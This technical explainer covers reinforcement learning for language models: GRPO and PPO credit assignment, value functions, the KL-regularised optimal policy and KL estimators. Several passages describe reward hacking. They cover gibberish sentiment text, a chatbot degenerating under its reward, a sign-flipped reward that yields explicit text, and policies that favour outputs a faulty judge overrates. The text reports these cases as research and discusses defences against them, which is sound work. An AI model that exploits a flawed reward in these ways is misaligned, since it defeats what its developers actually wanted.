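Averaging over draws works only if the policy sometimes samples the better tokens. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that translation models rarely sample them. They took next-token distributions over 30,715 tokens from a trained translation model and applied REINFORCE directly to each distribution. The target token earned a reward of 2, the other tokens among the ten initially most probable earned 1, and the rest earned 0.

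The conditions favoured learning, with a noiseless reward for a single token and a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one. Even so, the target became the most probable token after 100,000 updates only when it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose in a million updates, roughly the number in a real training run. In about half the cases where the translation model did not already rank the target first, it ranked the target fourth or lower.

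Tokens that were already probable became more probable, which Choshen and colleagues called the peakiness effect. The policy mostly samples these tokens, and any positive reward raises their probability further, even if a less probable token would be better.

This can happen when the reward is the same for every token. Suppose a policy answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and every answer earns 1. In the logistic example, each "yes" moves the parameter up by 0.1 units and each "no" moves it down by 0.9. These movements average to zero, but nine updates in ten make "yes" more likely, and a policy that meets a given context only a few times may never sample a "no" there. In the simulations, one update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, from 2.9 to 2.85.

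Choshen and colleagues trained a full German–English translation system. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1. They suspected that much of the gain came from a more concentrated distribution rather than from the information in the reward.

Poor credit assignment alone does not explain their result. The translation system's BLEU reward was already finer than one score per sentence, because they estimated it by sampling completions of each partial translation. Even more precise credit assignment would not help with a token that the policy never samples.

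### Does the reward matter after all?

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the choice of data had hidden the effect of the reward. Choshen and colleagues had used reinforcement learning on the same kind of text the model had already learned from, which left little to gain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested this case and a harder one, in which they adapted a model trained on the general WMT15 corpus to IWSLT14, a collection of talks. The table gives BLEU scores on the talks, using beam search with five candidates.

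| Training after the supervised stage | Model already trained on talks | Model new to talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on human translations of talks | – | 29.38 |

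In the new domain, training with an informative reward raised scores by 2 to 7 points, and variants that could lower the probability of bad translations did better than the plain BLEU reward. The table shows no change for the constant reward, but that score is probably the starting model's, because training at the normal learning rate made translations worse. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the constant reward gained 0.09 points on average.

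The constant reward also raised the average probability of the most likely token the most, by 115% compared with 89% for the plain BLEU reward, so a peakier distribution alone cannot explain the improvement. It may still contribute, since sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, made the distribution peakier and raised the score with the plain BLEU reward from 22.62 to 23.82.

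Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not reproduce the constant-reward gain even on familiar text, though they used different data and software. Their other gains on familiar text were at most about half a point, so a result like the one in 2019 is weak evidence about reinforcement learning where there is more to learn. Both teams do agree that these methods need a starting model that already produces some rewarded outputs.

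### *RL in Name Only?*

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) raised the same doubt about reasoning models in *RL in Name Only?*, arguing that GRPO is close to supervised training on the model's own filtered answers. Only the finished text receives a reward, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, so the update does not depend on what happened at intermediate steps. They concluded that the process reduces to a bandit problem, which is how Ahmadian and colleagues had already preferred to describe it.

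They then simplified GRPO's objective. If rewards are 0 or 1, every correct response to a prompt has the same advantage $\hat{A}^+$ and every wrong one has $\hat{A}^-$. Without the KL term, and with all importance ratios $\rho$ inside the clipping range, the gradient for a group of $G$ responses is

$$\frac{1}{G}\Big[\hat{A}^{+}\!\!\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}) \;+\; \hat{A}^{-}\!\!\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\Big]$$

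The left sum is maximum-likelihood training on correct responses. The right sum has a negative weight, so it lowers the likelihood of wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues replaced GRPO's weights, which depend on how often the policy succeeds, with equal weights for correct and wrong responses. They compared this "filtered" training with GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two Qwen2.5 models.

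| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 78.24 | 37.73 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 76.87 | 42.43 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct and wrong responses | 55.72 | 76.37 | 37.86 | 65.89 |
| Filtered, correct responses only | 51.71 | 74.98 | 44.01 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, wrong responses only | 55.27 | 76.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

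The methods scored similarly on GSM8K, including with models of seven and eight billion parameters. The Countdown results fit the argument less well, because with the larger model, filtered training on all responses scored 5.5 points lower than GRPO, and leaving out the wrong responses lowered the score by another 12 points. GRPO's weighting may therefore matter on harder tasks.

Some assumptions behind the algebra matter more than others. Dropping the KL penalty changed three of the four scores by less than 1.5 points. The algebra requires binary rewards, because graded scores do not divide responses into two groups that each share a single weight. The comparison with supervised training uses the term broadly, since ordinary supervised training has no wrong examples to push down. Raising correct responses with weight 1 and lowering wrong ones with weight −1 is REINFORCE with rewards of 1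 and −1. As the derivation of REINFORCE showed, every policy gradient is maximum-likelihood training on weighted samples, so all policy-gradient methods share GRPO's resemblance to supervised training.

The claim about bandits requires a separate assumption that every token gets equal credit, because a reward at the end does not imply this. In the two-token example, the only reward comes at the end, yet a first "a" has its own advantage, which a good value function could supply. Equal credit is a design choice in GRPO. The bandit description also fails when something other than the policy affects the next state. *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes a single response, which can be a bandit action, from a task with several turns, which has real transitions because the environment responds between turns.

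Samineni and colleagues also blamed shared credit for the growing length of reasoning models' answers, which others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. Because of GRPO's factor of $1/T$, each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 100. In their Countdown runs, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO, but stayed about as long as correct ones when training used only correct responses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same argument for PPO when it averages the loss over a response's tokens. However, the bias comes from the division by length, without which sharing credit equally would not lower the penalty per token for long wrong answers.

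### Giving tokens their own credit

PPO's value function was supposed to make up for the late score by predicting success after every token. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested these predictions in *VinePPO*. From each step of a seven-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH problems, they generated 256 continuations and took the share that succeeded as the true value. They then used the value network to choose among five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, it picked the best one hardly more often than chance. Yet a standard measure of its overall fit had looked good, at 0.7 to 0.9, so a value network can predict well on average and still be unable to rank alternatives.

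VinePPO replaces the network with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy samples nine continuations, and their average score estimates the value at that point. The step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. In the two-token example, about half the continuations from "a" succeed, so the first token's advantage is about +0.25 even when the full text is "aa". These estimates are unbiased, and sampling more continuations makes them less noisy.

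The method beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on MATH and GSM8K. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that a value network for a seven-billion-parameter model needs during training. Each iteration took up to twice as long for that model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but the updates were better, so the models still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 and 3 times as fast. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so with equal credit, much of each update goes to tokens that made little difference.

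Estimating the value of each step by sampling continuations takes many more tokens when solutions are long. If a solution of 20,000 tokens has 100 steps, and continuations average half its length, sampling nine from each step adds about nine million tokens for that one solution. A learned value function makes this sampling unnecessary if it is accurate.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, tried to make the value function accurate by also giving it other responses to the same prompt, together with their scores. From these it can infer what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to continue. It must not be given the score of the response it is evaluating, because it would then predict that score exactly and every token would have an advantage of zero. For tokens in the middle third of a response, adding the other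 responses and their scores cut the prediction error from 0.29 to 0.12.

They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 new samples and tested it on AIME 2025, where it had started at 9.5%. (With $\lambda = 0$, PPO relies only on the value function, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ almost only on the final score.)

| Method | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.96 |
| PPO, ordinary value function, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.29 |
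| PPO, ordinary value function, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.46 |
| PPO, in-context value function, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.56 |
| PPO, in-context value function, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.27 |

This changes how to interpret Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that rewards were highest at $\lambda = 1$. Relying on the value function is harmful when the function is poor and very useful when it is good. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its value function had also learned from many earlier responses that GRPO did not use. Manvi and colleagues kept the value function fixed and tested only one small model on mathematics. The method also needs enough memory to process many long responses at once.

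Process rewards score each step directly. They usually come from a reward model trained on labelled steps, which are expensive to collect and tied to one domain. Reward redistribution avoids the labels by dividing the final score among the tokens. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the starting policy to judge whether a response met a criterion. They measured how sensitive the judgement was to each token, turned these sensitivities into shares that add up to 1, and divided the reward accordingly.

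On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after GRPO with one score per response and 44.5 with redistributed rewards. In mathematics, reward redistribution scored 77.6% on MATH500, compared with 71.6% to 76.0% for three systems based on process reward models. However, one of those systems did better on the AMC 2023 competition, with 70% against 65%.

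In the two-token example, the text "aa" earns 0, so redistribution has nothing to divide and the correct first token still gets no credit. The judge's score may also be sensitive to a token that did not make the answer better. Zhang's survey therefore treats value functions, process reward models and judges as predictors of credit. Measuring a token's actual effect requires restarting from the same state with a different choice and comparing the outcomes. The comparison estimates the effect only for a particular way of continuing the text.

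### The case for one action

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, drew the opposite lesson from the failure of value networks. In their tests, the network's predictions for correct and incorrect solutions overlapped until the last few tokens, so credit depended more on a token's position than on its contribution. Their method, sequence-level PPO, drops intermediate values and uses a value model that takes only the prompt as input and predicts the chance $V(x)$ that the policy will solve it. Every token of the response has the advantage $r - V(x)$. Unlike GRPO, the method needs only one response per prompt.

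The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is about one point or less. Speed is the stronger argument for SPPO, which matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. Predicting whether a prompt is solvable also seems to be easy, since a value model with 1.5 billion parameters worked just as well for the larger policy, with an average of 58.56, and reduced memory use by 12.8%.

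These results, like VinePPO's, are evidence against poorly learned token values. They are weaker evidence against token-level credit, because the PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so their token values served only as baselines, and Wang and colleagues did not compare SPPO with sampled continuations. Their claim that SPPO's variance is independent of length is true of the advantage, which is a single number, but the gradient still multiplies that number by a sum over all the tokens. Like REINFORCE, SPPO would also lower the probability of the correct first token in "aa". So far they have tested the method only on tasks with verifiable outcomes.

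Treating everything the policy writes as one action is harder to justify when a model uses tools. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A single score for the whole task penalises a wrong tool call on the third turn as much as dozens of correct actions after it. The sequence-level formulation in *SeeUPO* treats each turn as an action, so credit can differ between turns without requiring a value for every token.

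## What does the KL penalty make the model aim for?

For any given reward, reference policy and β, a single distribution over responses maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty. It has a short formula, which shows what the penalty preserves and why a rare error in the reward can dominate that distribution.

### Melodies, molecules and dialogue

KL control, a branch of control theory, studies agents that pursue a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to a network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs. The network kept getting stuck on one note, and 63% of its notes fell in excessively repeated runs. A textbook on composition supplied rules for a reward, but the rules covered only part of what makes a melody pleasant. Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the network as the reference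 and maximised

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Multiplying by $c$ leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the objective now used for language models, where $c$ is written as β. They maximised it with variants of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, rather than with policy gradients.

With $c = 0.5$, the excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners clearly preferred the new melodies to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone chose notes that the frozen copy gave an average log-probability of −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 38. The network had 38 actions to choose from, so by this measure it had kept almost nothing from the songs.

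A second experiment, on strings of characters that encode molecules, exposed a limit of the method. The model learned to score well with a single repeated nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon, so Jaques and colleagues had to add reward terms against both. The final model still favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules. Carbon was already very probable under the reference, so the penalty did little to discourage it. The average drug-likeness of the molecules fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although drug-likeness was part of the reward.

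Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a chatbot in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They rewarded it for signs that people enjoyed the conversation, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and laughter, and for asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, in phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote plausible, cheerful replies. Versions with the penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7 out of 35 on the sum of five human ratings, while those without it scored between 10.6 and 11.9. The trained chatbots drew warmer reactions than the reference model but no higher ratings of quality.

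The same paper splits the penalty into two parts:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

The first part favours texts that are probable under the reference. The second part, including its minus sign, is the policy's entropy, so it favours variety. A policy trained with only the first part would settle on a single text.

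### Ziegler's modified reward

Ziegler and colleagues folded the penalty into the score of each text:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of $R$ over the policy's own texts equals the full objective. In the yes/no example, the policy has raised the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8, and β is 0.5. $R$ is now $1 - 0.5 \log 1.6 = 0.765$ for "yes" and $0 - 0.5 \log 0.4 = 0.458$ for "no". The weighted average is 0.704, as before. $R$ for "no" is higher than its reward of 0 because a text receives a bonus when the policy makes it less likely than it was under the reference.

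Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy within the range of texts on which the reward model is valid, since the reward model was trained on samples from the reference policy. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Choosing β is awkward because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's texts, and used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Even then, runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary:

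$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left( \frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2 \right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t (1 + K_\beta e_t), \qquad K_\beta = 0.1$$

If the target KL divergence is 10 nats and the policy's is 15, the relative error of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.2, so $e_t$ is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, $e_t$ is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. The limit makes β change gradually, so doubling it takes about 35 updates even when the policy is far beyond the target.

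The KL targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, with continuations of 24 tokens. Ten nats is a large divergence for so short a text, since it means the policy's samples were typically about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

### Sentiment with and without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human judges with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews so that they could study the trade-off with a known reward. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to continue passages from books, and the reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. When the model could move further from the reference, it earned a higher reward but wrote less natural text.

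Without the penalty, the model produced gibberish. For three different passages, every sample shown begins with an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The average reward was about +8.0, which means the classifier assigned the text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding an entropy bonus made the samples differ from one another, but they were still strings of adverbs and names, and the average reward was again about +8.0.

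The entropy bonus failed because it keeps only one of the KL penalty's two parts. Korbak (2024) notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with the uniform distribution as the reference. Under a uniform distribution every string of tokens is equally probable, and nearly all such strings are gibberish, so this reference doesn't steer the model toward fluent text as one trained on human text does.

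The KL penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward favours bad text. In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. The labellers' instructions treated sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model learned to write it in response to any prompt, however innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the result only afterwards.

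### The best policy in closed form

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

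$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ leaves a constant behind:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

Only the first term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and its score is $\beta \log Z$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short version of this proof, which needs no calculus.

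The result is much older than its use in language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory in the 2000s, and judges that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it. Dymetman also extends the proof to infinite sets of responses, provided $Z$ is finite.

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C.

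| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.28 | 2.84 |

At β = 1, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201, which add up to $Z = 1.346$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the third row. Because β is in the exponent, halving it squares each factor, so C's factor rises from 20.1 to 403. C is the rarest response at β = 1 but by far the most common at β = 0.5.

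The ratio of two responses' probabilities follows directly:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimum, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A response that is impossible under the reference stays impossible at any reward. If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under the reference. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) stress this point in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, the optimum therefore makes correct answers more common as a group without changing their relative frequencies. A trained model that concentrates on one correct answer when the reference had several has not reached this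 optimum.

### Reference as prior, reward as evidence

The last form of the objective shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this equivalence to reinterpret the method. Bayesian inference multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then normalises. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same structure, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood.

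They assumed that rewards are never positive and set β to 1, so that the likelihood would be a probability. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum is exactly the reference's distribution of texts given that they are inoffensive. The assumption about sign is mild, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged. In the three-response example, subtracting 3 gives rewards of −3, −2 and 0 and likelihoods of 0.050, 0.135 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149, as before.

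Other values of β fit this account if we read $1/\beta$ as the number of times the evidence counts. At β = 0.5, each likelihood is squared, as if two independent judges had given the same score. At β = 0.1, it is raised to the tenth power, as if ten judges had. Using a small β therefore amounts to placing great confidence in the reward.

This reading explains why the penalty does more than guard against bad rewards. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that this holds even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because the objective includes only reward, not variety. The penalty makes the prior's variety and fluency part of the target.

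This reading also separates failures where the target is wrong, because of the reward, the reference or β, from failures where training misses a good target. Other methods can aim at the same target, including one that needs no training, which is to sample from the reference and keep each text with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example, this keeps at most about one sample in 15 at β = 1 and one in 72 at β = 0.5. The number of samples needed for each text kept rises steeply as the target moves away from the reference.

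Korbak and colleagues went further and concluded that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argued that reward maximisation without a KL term makes models degenerate, whereas methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. Their main example was generative distributional control, which minimises the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order. Their argument supports the importance of the target distribution more than it supports rejecting reinforcement learning. Describing KL-regularised training as reward maximisation or as divergence minimisation gives the same objective up to a constant, so the choice of description cannot affect what an algorithm does. Developers have also since trained strong reasoning models without a KL penalty (β = 0).

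### Why training may stop short of the target

Such models may avoid collapse partly because their training ends early. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that training starts from the reference policy and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy usually stays close to the reference even without an explicit penalty. The formula describes the end point of an ideal optimisation, and actual policies can differ from it.

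Ziegler and colleagues measured how far PPO fell short of the optimum in the sentiment experiment. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was well below the best possible at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. At large divergences, estimating the optimum required more samples than they could draw, so the gap there is unknown.

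A network may also be unable to represent the target. $\pi^*$ is a distribution over whole texts, but a language model must produce it one token at a time. Summing the formula over all the ways a text might continue gives the next-token probabilities that this requires:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[ e^{r/\beta} \mid s_t, y_t \big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[ e^{r/\beta} \mid s_t \big]}$$

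The expectations are over the reference's completions. In the earlier two-token example, only "ab" earned a reward of 1. If the reference is uniform and β is 1, the average of $e^r$ is 1.86 after a first "a" and 1.43 before any token, so the probability of a first "a" rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Calculating this exactly for a long text requires predicting, at every token, the reward of the finished text, which learned value functions often do badly. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe training as a search for the closest distribution that the network can represent.

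They listed further limits of their account. It gives little guidance on choosing β, and it did not explain why an earlier study by Bai and colleagues had found reward rising roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula does suggest a partial explanation. If rewards on the reference's texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum at a given β has an average reward $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than the reference's, at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating β gives

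$$\text{gain in reward} = \sigma \sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, moving 2 nats from the reference policy gains 2 units of reward, and moving 8 nats gains only 4. However, this relation compares optimal policies at different values of β, and a policy partway through training may not be optimal for any of them.

### When the reward is wrong about a rare response

In the three-response example, suppose that C's reward of 3 is an error and that C is really worth 0. The average proxy reward still rises from 0.12 under the reference to 0.63 at β = 1 and 2.28 at β = 0.5. The true average, which comes only from B, rises from 0.09 to 0.182 at β = 1. It then falls to 0.119 at β = 0.5, because C makes up 72% of the policy's output and displaces the responses that the reward scored correctly.

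Korbak argues that a human-derived prior is a useful safety constraint because nobody can be sure of having the right reward. However, a large enough reward error can outweigh the KL penalty. If a type of text has total probability $p$ under the reference, a policy that writes only that type, in the reference's proportions, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$. For a flaw found in one text in a thousand, this is 6.9 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.69 at β = 0.1. If the reward overrates flawed texts by more than 0.69 and rewards are otherwise equal, a policy that writes only those texts scores better than the reference. The penalty depends on the total probability of the flawed texts, so it can be small even when each one is very improbable.

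*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation in a simple model. Good outputs are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives the bad ones a positive score $\gamma$. The reference produces bad outputs with total probability $\epsilon$. If β is the weight of the penalty (the paper uses β for its inverse), the optimal model's odds of producing a bad output are $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times the reference's.

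Suppose a fraction $\epsilon = 0.001$ of the reference's outputs are bad, and the judge scores them $\gamma = 1$ higher than good ones. The judge's mean squared error on the reference's outputs is 0.004, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy check. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of producing a bad output are 22,000 times the reference's, and 96% of its outputs are bad.

Human labels can correct the judge, but the reference's outputs seldom include the ones the judge scores wrongly. Suppose there are 1,000 different bad outputs, and each label corrects the score of only the output labelled. A theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that even 1.8 million labels on the reference's samples would, with at least 95% probability, leave more than a fifth of the optimised policy's outputs bad. They propose envelope sampling, which draws the outputs to label from a policy already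 optimised against the faulty judge and gives extra weight to that policy's rarer outputs. About 20,000 labels would then correct every bad output with at least 95% probability. Real reward models generalise from one text to similar ones, so they should need far fewer labels with either method. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with the reference's samples did not.

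## How is the KL penalty estimated, and which versions give the right gradient?

Like the expected reward, the KL penalty is an average over too many texts to list, so training software estimates it from the texts already sampled for the reward. Several common estimates have the right value on average but the wrong gradient, which is what training uses to update the model.

### Three estimators

For a text $y$ sampled from the policy, let $\delta = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) / \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The usual estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

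$$k_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} (\log \delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta$$

$k_1$ is unbiased because the KL divergence is its average over the policy's texts. However, it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference gives the text a higher probability than the policy does. $k_3$ adds the term $\delta - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages to zero over the policy's texts because the probabilities of both models sum to 1, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. The term offsets much of the variation in $k_1$, and $k_3$ is never negative. $k_2$ is biased, but the bias is small when the two models are similar.

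Suppose a single token has two options. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The exact KL divergence is then 0.144 nats.

| Estimator | Value for option 1 | Value for option 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

$k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the exact value, but the standard deviation is 0.55 for $k_1$ and 0.05 for $k_3$. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the same advantage for $k_3$ in simulations with 100 options.

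$k_3$ loses its advantage when the policy gives very low probability to something that is still likely under the reference. Suppose the policy's probabilities for two options are 0.999 and 0.001 and the reference's are 0.5 each. The exact divergence is 0.685, and $k_3$ is 0.193 for the common option and 493 for the rare one. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of missing the rare option, in which case $k_3$ gives an estimate of 0.193 and $k_1$ gives 0.692. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed the same problem with two bell curves, the sampled one much narrower than the reference. The true divergence was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, $k_1$ averaged 1.13 every time, while $k_3$ averaged between 0.66 and 0.98.

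### An unbiased value and an unbiased gradient

The parameters $\theta$ affect the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways, because they change both the value of $k$ for each text and how often the policy writes that text. The product rule and the log-derivative trick give a term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

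Most software computes only one of these terms. If a developer adds $k$ to the loss, automatic differentiation produces the first term, because it cannot differentiate through the sampling. If the developer subtracts $\beta k$ from the reward instead, the software treats $k$ as a fixed number and REINFORCE produces the second term.

In the two-option example, let the probability of option 1 be the logistic function of $\theta$. The exact gradient of the KL divergence is 0.275, so lowering $\theta$ reduces the penalty. The table shows the average gradient for each choice.

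| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.275 |
| $k_2$ | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| $k_3$ | 0.250 | 0.025 |

$k_1$ belongs in the reward, where Ziegler and colleagues put it. In the loss, its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, because the reference does not depend on $\theta$. This gradient averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline's contribution does, so the penalty has no effect on average. Each sample still contributes 0.5 or −0.5 to the gradient, so the penalty only adds noise.

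When $k_2$ is used in the loss, it gives the right gradient even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL. Its derivative is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the same term that $k_1$ contributes through the reward. Liu et al. (2025) and Tang and Munos (2025) each proved this.

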